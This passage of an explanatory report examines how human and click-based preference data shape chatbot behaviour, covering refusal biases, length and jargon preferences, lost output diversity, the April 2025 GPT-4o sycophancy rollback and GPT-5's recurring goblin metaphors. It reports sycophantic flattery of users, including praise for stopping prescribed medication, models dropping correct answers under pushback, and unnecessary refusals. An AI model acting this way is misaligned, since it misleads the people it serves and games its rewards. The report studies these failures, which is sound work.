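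| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity (+14) | Going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | An informative answer instead of a refusal or brief reply (+44) | Declining to give opinions on controversial topics (−14) |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice (+31) | A brief reply with little substance (−12) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | A reflective, essay-like answer (+10) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34) |
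| Tülu 3 | Coherent, fluent language (+43) | A short, minimal answer (−34) |

Raters generally liked direct, relevant answers, but most other preferences depended on the dataset. Movva and colleagues used an AI model to check 10,000 pairs of answers from each dataset for the same traits. Raters on Reddit and Chatbot Arena tended to prefer answers with flippant jokes, while those in HH-RLHF tended to reject them. Arena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, which PRISM's raters disliked more than any other trait in this comparison. Reddit users favored critical answers that stressed negative consequences, but Community Alignment's raters disliked them.

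The setting probably explains some of this. A Reddit joke entertains everyone reading the thread, whereas PRISM encouraged people to discuss subjects such as abortion and religion. Even on Reddit, humour mattered less than substance. Concise, direct advice added 31 points, slang added 7, and a joke in place of advice added 3.

The datasets differ most clearly on refusals. On Chatbot Arena, refusing had the largest effect of any feature, and answers that avoided sexual descriptions also lost 14 points. The second effect remained when Movva and colleagues removed every pair containing an explicit refusal. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, voters almost always chose the answer that the researchers considered unsafe. These pairs include explicit sexual requests and a comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers. Some developers would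 allow that story, so part of the effect may reflect a reasonable dislike of unnecessary refusals.

Raters in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF favour refusing harmful requests. A developer who mixes these datasets with Arena data may therefore train a reward model to score similar answers in opposite ways. The model's safety behaviour could then depend on how many pairs came from each source.

Movva and colleagues tried correcting the Arena labels. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%. The paper's abstract gives this gain of about 37 percentage points as "+37%". Scores on the other parts of the test, including maths and following instructions,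 did not change significantly.

The correction used only a thousand labels, while the two Arena releases contained about 240,000 comparisons before filtering. It undid a strong bias, but the corrected model still failed more than half of the safety questions. The experiment tested how a reward model ranks answers, and didn't measure how often a chatbot trained with that reward model would give harmful answers or refuse harmless requests.

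The same votes determine a public ranking of chatbots. When the researchers recalculated the ratings with the corrected labels, 16 of 30 models' ratings changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A company that wants a high place on the original ranking has an incentive to make its model refuse less.

### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

Formatting is one of the more consistent preferences, but raters still disagree about it. On average, Community Alignment's raters disliked prose more than any other feature, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred it to lists. Training with a single reward score for everyone will tend to make lists the default for that minority too. Learning each person's taste in formatting from up to 16 of their conversations slightly improved predictions of their other choices.

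Because the audit holds length constant, it can't show how much raters or reward models favour length itself. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested length along with list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For each trait, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate it, then rewrite those versions to remove the exaggeration, so that both members of a pair had been rewritten and should have differed mainly in the trait. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait, and the researchers compared the majority choice with those of reward models and AI judges.

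Reward models chose the list version 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. People liked lists too, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs testing jargon or vagueness, mostly because they chose jargon-heavy and vague answers much more often than people did. One vague answer in the study says that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being", while the specific version says that it reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes.

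All four reward models were trained on the same public preference data, so the researchers examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one answer in a pair used a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. Across the traits in the controlled pairs, human choices had a weak negative correlation with the exaggerated trait, averaging −0.12, while the reward model's correlation was +0.36.

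Like length, jargon can become a shortcut to a higher score if technical language often accompanies real expertise in ordinary data. A chatbot could then score higher by calling fat loss "adipocyte lipolysis" without offering any more expertise about exercise.

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected answer exaggerated a trait. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. For lists, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the original model's preference for lists had been close to people's and the new data overcorrected it. A developer using this method therefore needs to know how much people like a trait before training a model to avoid it.

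### A preference for familiar text

Some effects of preference training appear only across many answers to the same prompt. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 78% of the time. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 more than half the time.

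Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute part of this loss of variety to raters. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters share this tendency, they will favour answers to which a base model already gives a high probability. The paper calls this typicality bias and writes the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α·log π_ref(y)

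Here r_true is the answer's actual usefulness, and α is the strength of the preference for familiar text. (The paper also includes a noise term that depends only on the prompt, so it has no effect on which answer wins.)

Putting this reward into the formula for the best RLHF policy gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp[(r_true(y) + α·log π_ref(y)) / β]

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Since exp[(α/β)·log π_ref(y)] equals π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, this becomes

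π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes the exponent γ larger than 1, which makes likely answers likelier and unlikely ones rarer.

Suppose two jokes are equally good and have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 under the reference model. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, γ is 5. Raising the probabilities to the fifth power gives 0.078 and 0.010, which become 0.88 and 0.12 when rescaled to add up to one. With the same α, raters would choose the more familiar joke only 54% of the time, but the trained model would tell it 88% of the time.

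The effect is strongest when answers are about equally good, as many jokes, stories and names are. In this example, the less familiar joke would become as common as the other if its true reward were about 0.2 higher. The gap between right and wrong answers to a maths problem is usually much larger, so familiarity matters less.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more probable text more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's. This is good evidence that probable text gets higher ratings, but the reason is less certain. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also use more common wording. Because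 the researchers measured probability per token, these values of α can't simply be put into the formula to calculate γ for a real chatbot.

For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models, which often reused names such as Elara and Elias. These names are far more frequent in chatbot fiction than in human writing. A general preference for familiar text doesn't obviously explain that, so the models' defaults may also have other causes. The paper also reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring pattern involving Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

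### Which stage narrows the output

Because Ai2 released Olmo 3's intermediate models, researchers can measure how varied the model's answers are after each training stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras sampled 16 answers to each prompt from the 7-billion-parameter versions and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks. Ai2 trained the RL-Zero models by reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

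| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

Think's answers lost most of their variety before any preference training. Much of the reasoning in its SFT examples came from two models, and Karouzos and colleagues suspect that this narrow source caused the loss. Instruct started from Think's SFT model, and its answers regained some variety after further training on examples from a wider range of sources. This fits their explanation, although the second round of training might itself have had some effect. DPO then removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, which had little left.

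No person labelled Olmo 3's preference pairs, so human taste can't have directly caused the DPO losses. Typicality bias could still have reached the model through the AI systems that wrote or judged the answers.

Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a programming test, but 83% remained on IFEval, the instruction-following test. For creative writing, the effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. An AI judge still preferred the Think and Instruct stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept almost all its variety but wrote stories no better than the base model's.

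Think's answers to PRISM's questions about values lost 78% of their variety. They still contradicted one another fairly often, so similarly worded answers did not always share a viewpoint. The measurements can't show which viewpoints became rarer.

Jang and colleagues found a more gradual decline in OLMo 2. They asked each version to choose at random according to stated probabilities, such as a 70% chance of one option and 30% of another. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1, the average error was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. A version of Mistral 7B trained with SFT but not RLHF also did worse than its base model, so the problem can appear without preference training. Further pretraining on code did not harm another model's performance.

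### Getting variety back

The trained model can still produce much of the missing variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues ask a chatbot for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of one joke. The most likely single joke tends to be a stereotype, but the most likely list with probabilities can resemble the range that the base model learned. In creative writing, this kind of prompt made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Jang and colleagues found that a model could describe a probability distribution with an average error of 0.03, but its error was 0.52 when it drew from the distribution one answer at a time.

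Banning common character names mostly led models to overuse other names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had better results when a model wrote the story with placeholders and then proposed several sets of names with probabilities. A program chose among the sets, avoiding names that had already appeared often. The chance that two characters drawn from a model's stories shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%.

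Training can also restore variety if the developer knows what range of answers to aim for. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two independently sampled answers match. For the two jokes above, the probability of a match rises from 52% before preference training to 79% after it. The researchers prove that

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

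where p is the target distribution, q is the model's distribution, and C is the probability of a match. If SFT brings the model close enough to the target, its variety must therefore also approach the target's.

Researchers fine-tuned four chatbots on human answers to three large surveys. Before this training, three of the four repeated answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. With enough data, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models began with more variety than human programmers, and training reduced it. Whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows or widens a model's output therefore depends on the starting model and the training examples.

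Reinforcement learning can work in either direction too. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, used GRPO with a reward that depends on how common an answer is within its group:

A = 2·(target probability − share of the other rollouts with the same answer)

Suppose a model should simulate a fair coin, and seven of its eight rollouts are heads. Each heads rollout matches six of the other seven, so its A is 2 × (0.5 − 6/7), or about −0.71. The single tails rollout matches none of the others, so its A is 1. Training therefore makes tails more likely. In another test, the coin should land on heads 0.5% of the time. A small Qwen model gave heads a probability of 67.8% before training and 4.1% afterwards, still about eight times the target.

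Both training methods need a target distribution, such as survey results or the stated odds of a coin flip. A request for a story about a bear has no such distribution, so a developer would first have to decide which stories the model should tell and how often.

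## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a habit researchers call sycophancy. One of the update's new training signals was users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These users were judging replies to their own questions, sometimes about their own plans, arguments and feelings, so they had more at stake than the hired raters who label most preference datasets.

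### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In one widely shared example, it congratulated a user who reported stopping prescribed psychiatric medication. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to limit the damage, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

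OpenAI explained the episode twice. The first and shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much attention to "short-term feedback" and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It adds that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. The second, dated 2 May, describes the training.

Each GPT-4o update involved new post-training. OpenAI's researchers often test many small changes separately and then combine them in one model. This update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the model's sycophancy when combined with the others.

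### Clicks as a reward

During reinforcement learning, GPT-4o's answers are rewarded for several things, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considers these clicks useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believes the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Clicks sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

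A new reward can have this effect even if the old one doesn't change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward gives an honest criticism of a business plan 1.0 and a flattering reply 0.4, while the click reward gives them 0.2 and 1.0. If clicks have 20% of the total weight, the honest criticism scores 0.84 and the flattering reply 0.52. If clicks have half the weight, the scores are 0.6 and 0.7. The flattering reply scores higher once clicks have more than about 43% of the weight. OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.

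Neither account reports an experiment that removed the click reward and kept the other changes. OpenAI therefore presents the click reward as a likely contributor, not the proven cause. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increases it broadly.

In a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback for years but seemed to be using it as a reward for the first time. The company's first account mentions this feedback as an ordinary part of shaping its models, so perhaps only its direct use as a reward was new.

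### Why the tests missed it

Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which cover maths, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, a category that does not include someone seeking praise for a bad idea. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discourages it and OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

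The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. But these tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, so this one could not independently check a reward made from the same clicks. A model trained to earn more thumbs-ups should earn more of them whether its answers have become more useful or only more pleasing. Gao and colleagues could see the decline in their study of over-optimization because a separate "gold" judge scored the answers. OpenAI's nearest equivalent was its expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model.

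Some of those testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the user data and later said this was "the wrong call". Willison thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers, though that is easier to see in hindsight because the testers' complaint was vaguer than the metrics.

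OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour or personality problems block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to run an opt-in trial phase for some updates, publish fuller release notes, give more weight to long-term satisfaction and offer users a choice of default personalities.

### When training increases agreement

Suppose people prefer agreeable answers only slightly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training will turn such a preference into a more sycophantic model. They count an answer as sycophantic if it endorses a false belief that the user has stated or implied. For example, a user asks, "Can muscle turn into fat if you don't exercise?" and adds that they think the answer is yes. (It can't.)

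Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The best policy under RLHF multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z, so its rate of agreement is

E[A·exp(r/β)] / Z, where Z = E[exp(r/β)]

E stands for the average over answers from the starting model. Subtracting the starting rate, E[A], gives

change in agreement = (E[A·exp(r/β)] − E[A]·E[exp(r/β)]) / Z = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

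The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Since Z is always positive, agreement becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the exponentiated reward among the starting model's answers. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this report's β.) The proof works for any trait, so A could also stand for an apology or a bulleted list.

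Because A is either 0 or 1, the formula simplifies to

change in agreement = p·(1 − p)·(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the starting rate of agreement, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over corrections.

Suppose the starting model agrees about the muscle 40% of the time, and the reward is 1 for agreement and 0.5 for a correction. With that gap, raters would choose agreement only 62% of the time. At β = 0.25, m₁ is exp(4), or 54.6, and m₀ is exp(2), or 7.4, which makes Z about 26.3. The change is 0.4 × 0.6 × (54.6 − 7.4) / 26.3, or 0.43, so the trained model agrees about 83% of the time. If it had started at 1%, the same rewards would have raised it to only 7%, because training has more effect when the starting model already gives both kinds of answer.

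When β is large, there is a simpler test:

change in agreement ≈ p·(1 − p)·(mean reward for agreeing − mean reward for correcting) / β

Agreement then rises if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. In the muscle example, it rises from 40% to just over 41% at β = 10.

When training changes the model more strongly, the kind of answer with the higher average score can become less common. Suppose agreement always earns 1, while nine corrections in ten earn 0 and the tenth is excellent and earns 3. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.3, and at β = 2 its share of answers rises from 40% to 45%. At β = 0.25, the excellent corrections dominate and agreement falls to about 0.2%. A few flattering answers with extremely high scores could instead increase agreement's share.

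### Do raters reward agreement?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave the first evidence from preference data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 traits, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. The pairs came from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset. They then fitted a model to predict the human raters' choices from those traits. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as accurate as a large reward model trained on the same data.

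Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. The effect was modest, since no single trait changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favored truthful answers, so training on these labels would reward a model both for agreeing with the user and for telling the truth, which conflict whenever the user is wrong.

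Sharma and colleagues also used the reward model behind Claude 2 to select answers. Stronger selection increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. The selected answers were more truthful when they added a request for truthful responses to the conversation that the reward model scored. The reward model could apparently give truthful answers higher scores in cases where it otherwise gave flattering ones higher scores.

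Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favor answers that agree with the user. They took factual questions from Sharma's test set in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that prioritized factual accuracy, then scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

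On the other 60 to 70% of prompts, the reward models favoured the corrections. When the researchers sampled more answers from another model and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward models favoured agreement and fell on the rest. The 30 to 40% figure may partly reflect style, because the researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of answers and did not control for length or warmth, which reward models may also favour.

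Balancing a dataset politically would not remove this kind of bias. If raters prefer answers that match the user's view on gun control, whichever view that is, the labels favour neither side of the debate. The reward model can still learn to give higher scores to answers that agree with the user.

### What base models already do

Preference labels can't account for all sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from five families, including OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, before and after different stages of post-training. They used multiple-choice questions and read the probability of each answer directly from the model.

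Every base model shifted towards an answer that someone in the prompt had endorsed, as in "I think the answer is B." The shift was larger for a professor than for a speaker known to be unreliable. A text predictor could learn this from pretraining, since an expert's statement in a document is a reasonable clue to what comes next.

The models' tendency to back down when a user objects had a different origin. After a model had answered correctly, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained model abandoned them more often than its base model did. Some post-trained models had been through only SFT, so this tendency can start before preference training. When the objection named another answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as shaky ones. Yao and colleagues interpret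 this as compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence should have kept its firmer answers more often.

Their measurements also help explain why earlier studies disagree about which stage is responsible. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim shifts the log-odds by more than the answer's original lead. Suppose a claim shifts the log-odds by 2 in both a base model whose answer leads by 1 and a post-trained model whose answer leads by 3. Only the base model will switch, so counting changed answers would make the post-trained model look less deferential, even though both gave the claim the same weight. The models in this study had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions leave no room for flattery, so the results may not carry over to a product like ChatGPT.

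### Advice about personal conflicts

OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Questions of this kind often have no correct answer to look up. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) examined how 11 models answer them and how the answers affect people.

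The paper's headline result is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", where 49 is a difference in percentage points. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rates were on average 48 points higher. The summary's 49 comes from rounding or combining the results slightly differently. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list each model's rate, from 77% for Mistral 7B to 94% for DeepSeek-V3. The average is about 87%, so the models endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as people did.

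GPT-4o's rate was 91%. The researchers used its November 2024 version, so the tendency to side with users was not limited to the update that OpenAI withdrew.

These percentages cover only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected what the user had done. The researchers left out neutral or ambiguous answers, which made up more than half of each model's answers. The human advice came from newspaper columnists and popular Reddit comments, which may be blunter than advice from a friend. On posts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average.

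The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. Half used a version instructed to treat their actions as justified, and the rest used one instructed to treat them as unjustified. The first group rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the answers' quality 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use the model again. In another experiment, telling participants that the advice came from an AI system rather than a person did not significantly reduce its effect on their judgement.

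If a developer turned ratings like these into a reward, agreeing answers would score higher on average, and even light training would make them more common. But the experiment compared only supportive and disapproving answers. Cheng and colleagues left out neutral ones because readers often took them as agreement. People might rate an answer that sympathises with them and also explains the other person's view just as highly as one that simply takes their side.

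### Would better-informed raters help?

One reply is that the raters don't know enough, and that well-informed raters would remove the effect. The covariance formula partly supports this. If informed raters reversed the rewards in the muscle example, so that corrections earned 1 and agreement 0.5, agreement would fall from 40% to about 8%. Sharma and colleagues also recommend moving beyond the unaided judgement of non-experts.

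How much this would help depends on why raters favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that some raters share the user's mistake, while others know better but prefer the more supportive answer. Expertise addresses the first reason but may do little about the second unless a developer also tells raters to put accuracy before comfort.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that training will produce more sycophancy when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answer, because that person is the most likely to share a mistake in it. InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged answers to other people's prompts, whereas thumbs-up clicks come from the users who wrote the prompts. OpenAI also can't select the users who click for their knowledge, as it can with contractors.

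Personal disputes are harder still. The people in Cheng's live experiment knew more about their own conflicts than any outside rater could, but they still preferred the model that took their side. OpenAI's expert testers knew its behaviour guidelines well and still did not identify the problem as sycophancy. I expect that using informed raters would remove much of the agreement with factual errors, but much less of the undeserved reassurance.

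### A penalty for agreement, and newer models

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward instead of the raters. On prompts that contain a false belief, training would use

corrected reward = r − λ·A, with λ = β·log(m₁ / m₀)

and no penalty if that value is negative. In the muscle example, λ is 0.25 × log(54.6 / 7.4), or 0.5. That cancels the advantage of agreeing, and the rate stays at 40%. They prove that, of all the policies that don't increase agreement, this one is closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. The penalty should therefore disturb the other effects of training as little as possible.

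The penalty only prevents an increase in agreement with users' errors, so a model that started out agreeing with 40% of them would still do so. A developer also needs a program that can recognise agreement and false beliefs. Users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a policy may learn to exploit the program's mistakes. The researchers did not train a model with their penalty. They cite an experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty, using a reward model to choose among sampled answers.

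Developers now report sycophancy results when they release models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, scored 70 to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions, and Google reported a reduction for Gemini 3. Both results are relative to earlier models, so they don't show how often the new models are still sycophantic. On BrokenMath, a 2025 test built from plausible but false mathematical claims, the best model still went along with them 29% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all of these, including the 11 in Cheng's study, so the 87% endorsement rate describes chatbots in 2025 rather than the leading ones in late 2026.

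## The GPT-5 models that kept mentioning goblins

Between November 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5 models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. An answer might call a stubborn software bug a little goblin. The habit did far less harm than the flattery of the GPT-4o update, and it is easier to trace because a program can count words like "goblin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes the habit to a reward that the company had intended for only one of ChatGPT's optional personalities.

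### How OpenAI found the cause

After GPT-5.1 came out in November, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI staff checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not alarm staff at the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of mentions per thousand answers.

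GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase and a second investigation. ChatGPT users can choose a personality, which adds instructions to the system prompt. The instructions for the "Nerdy" personality told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per answer with Nerdy as without it. If the model had picked up an internet trend, the mentions would probably have been spread more evenly across personalities.

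The Nerdy prompt calls for whimsy, which explains part of that gap. But goblins had become more common with successive models, and the researchers suspected that training was amplifying them. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

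Questions about fantasy games attract both goblins and playful prose, so the two could appear together because of the topic. Comparing answers to the same task rules out that explanation. It also helps predict the effect of training. By the covariance formula used for sycophancy, goblins should become more common if answers that mention them tend to get higher rewards. This could happen even if the scoring had nothing to do with creatures. If the answers with goblins also had better jokes, a reward for jokes would have increased both.

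The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the scores came from a reward model trained on human comparisons, an AI judge or something else.

### How the reward leaked

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI found that goblin mentions rose during training by nearly the same relative proportion with and without that prompt. To use invented numbers, if the share of answers mentioning goblins quadrupled from 1% to 4% with the prompt, it might also have quadrupled without it, from 0.02% to 0.08%.

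One likely reason is that the same weights produce every answer. If training adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a creature metaphor in all contexts, it multiplies the probability of a rare metaphor by about the same factor everywhere. Adding log 4, or about 1.4, would produce the fourfold rise in both cases. The Nerdy reward didn't prevent this because it scored only answers written with the Nerdy prompt.

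Another reward that favoured whimsy in every condition could have produced the same parallel growth. The audit makes this less likely because one signal stood out, but OpenAI reports no training run without that signal and writes only that the evidence "suggests" transfer. It also says that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. Reinforcement learning amplifies what a model already writes, so it does not explain why the models first mentioned goblins.

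### From rollouts to the next model

OpenAI describes a loop through which a habit can grow:

1. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The word becomes more common in the model's rollouts.
4. Developers use some of those rollouts as SFT examples.
5. A model trained on the examples uses the word more readily.

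The fourth step matters because SFT trains the model to imitate every word of an example, including a goblin that did not make the answer better. If developers also drop the Nerdy prompt from the example, the model learns to use the word in ordinary replies. The next round of reinforcement learning then starts with a higher rate of goblin mentions. If each round tripled the rate and SFT preserved the gain, the share of answers mentioning goblins would rise from 0.1% to 2.7% in three rounds.

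OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026 and never offered it with GPT-5.5. Yet GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even excluding GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers. Its training had begun before anyone found the cause, and its SFT data contained many examples with those words. Further searching identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other overused creatures, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 for a unicorn, it made a drawing from text characters that looks more like a goblin, which The Decoder reproduces in *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

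The SFT data may not fully explain the tic in GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't say how many examples contained the tic, which model wrote them, or whether the Nerdy reward was still active during GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning.

### What each fix did

Retiring Nerdy removed the instructions under which goblins were most common, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers fell, but the model's weights did not change. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out examples containing creature words so that new models would not imitate them. Such a filter works only on tics that someone has already noticed. It can also delete legitimate uses of a word, which is presumably why the researchers checked how the models used "frog".

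As a stopgap for GPT-5.5, OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt against mentioning goblins, pigeons or any other creature "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Willison (2026) quoted the line on 28 April, the day before OpenAI published its explanation. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. It suppresses the habit only where it is present, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the model to mention goblins again.

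The habit was hard to reproduce on demand. In the LessWrong post *goblin mode 24 hours later*, written before OpenAI's explanation appeared, a user reports asking several GPT-5 models to name a creature beginning with G. GPT-5.5 said "giraffe" all ten times. It also didn't mention goblins in ten replies about what it would like to discuss in a conversation on fantasy. The user took these results as evidence that RLHF was not the cause.

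But OpenAI had found the creatures in metaphors, especially in playful answers, and a direct question about animals doesn't test for that. Ten samples are also too few to reliably detect a rare habit. If one answer in a hundred mentioned a goblin, a set of ten answers would have no goblins about 90% of the time.

### Reproducing the leak in small models

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested when a habit learned under one system prompt spreads to others. They had a model answer ordinary requests in a nerdy style and always include a goblin, then used SFT to train small Qwen and Llama models on the answers. Each training run used a single system prompt, such as the opening line of the Nerdy prompt.

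After training with that line, the model mostly showed the habit only when the line was present. It mentioned goblins 61.9 percentage points more often with the line than on average with other prompts. Training with "You are a helpful assistant" spread the habit much further. Qwen3-4B then mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers with that prompt and 39.4% with others.

Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by supposing that a model has a default persona, which influences its answers in every context, and local personas that particular prompts call up. In their account, training under a prompt close to the default changes what all the personas share. They measured closeness by comparing the network's average internal activity with and without each prompt. In Qwen3-4B, habits trained under more distant prompts spread less widely, with an average correlation of 0.72 across four habits.

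Earlier training could also make a habit learned later spread. The table shows the share of answers that mention goblins, averaged over three system prompts used for the later training.

| Goblin training | With the later training's prompt | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| One system prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
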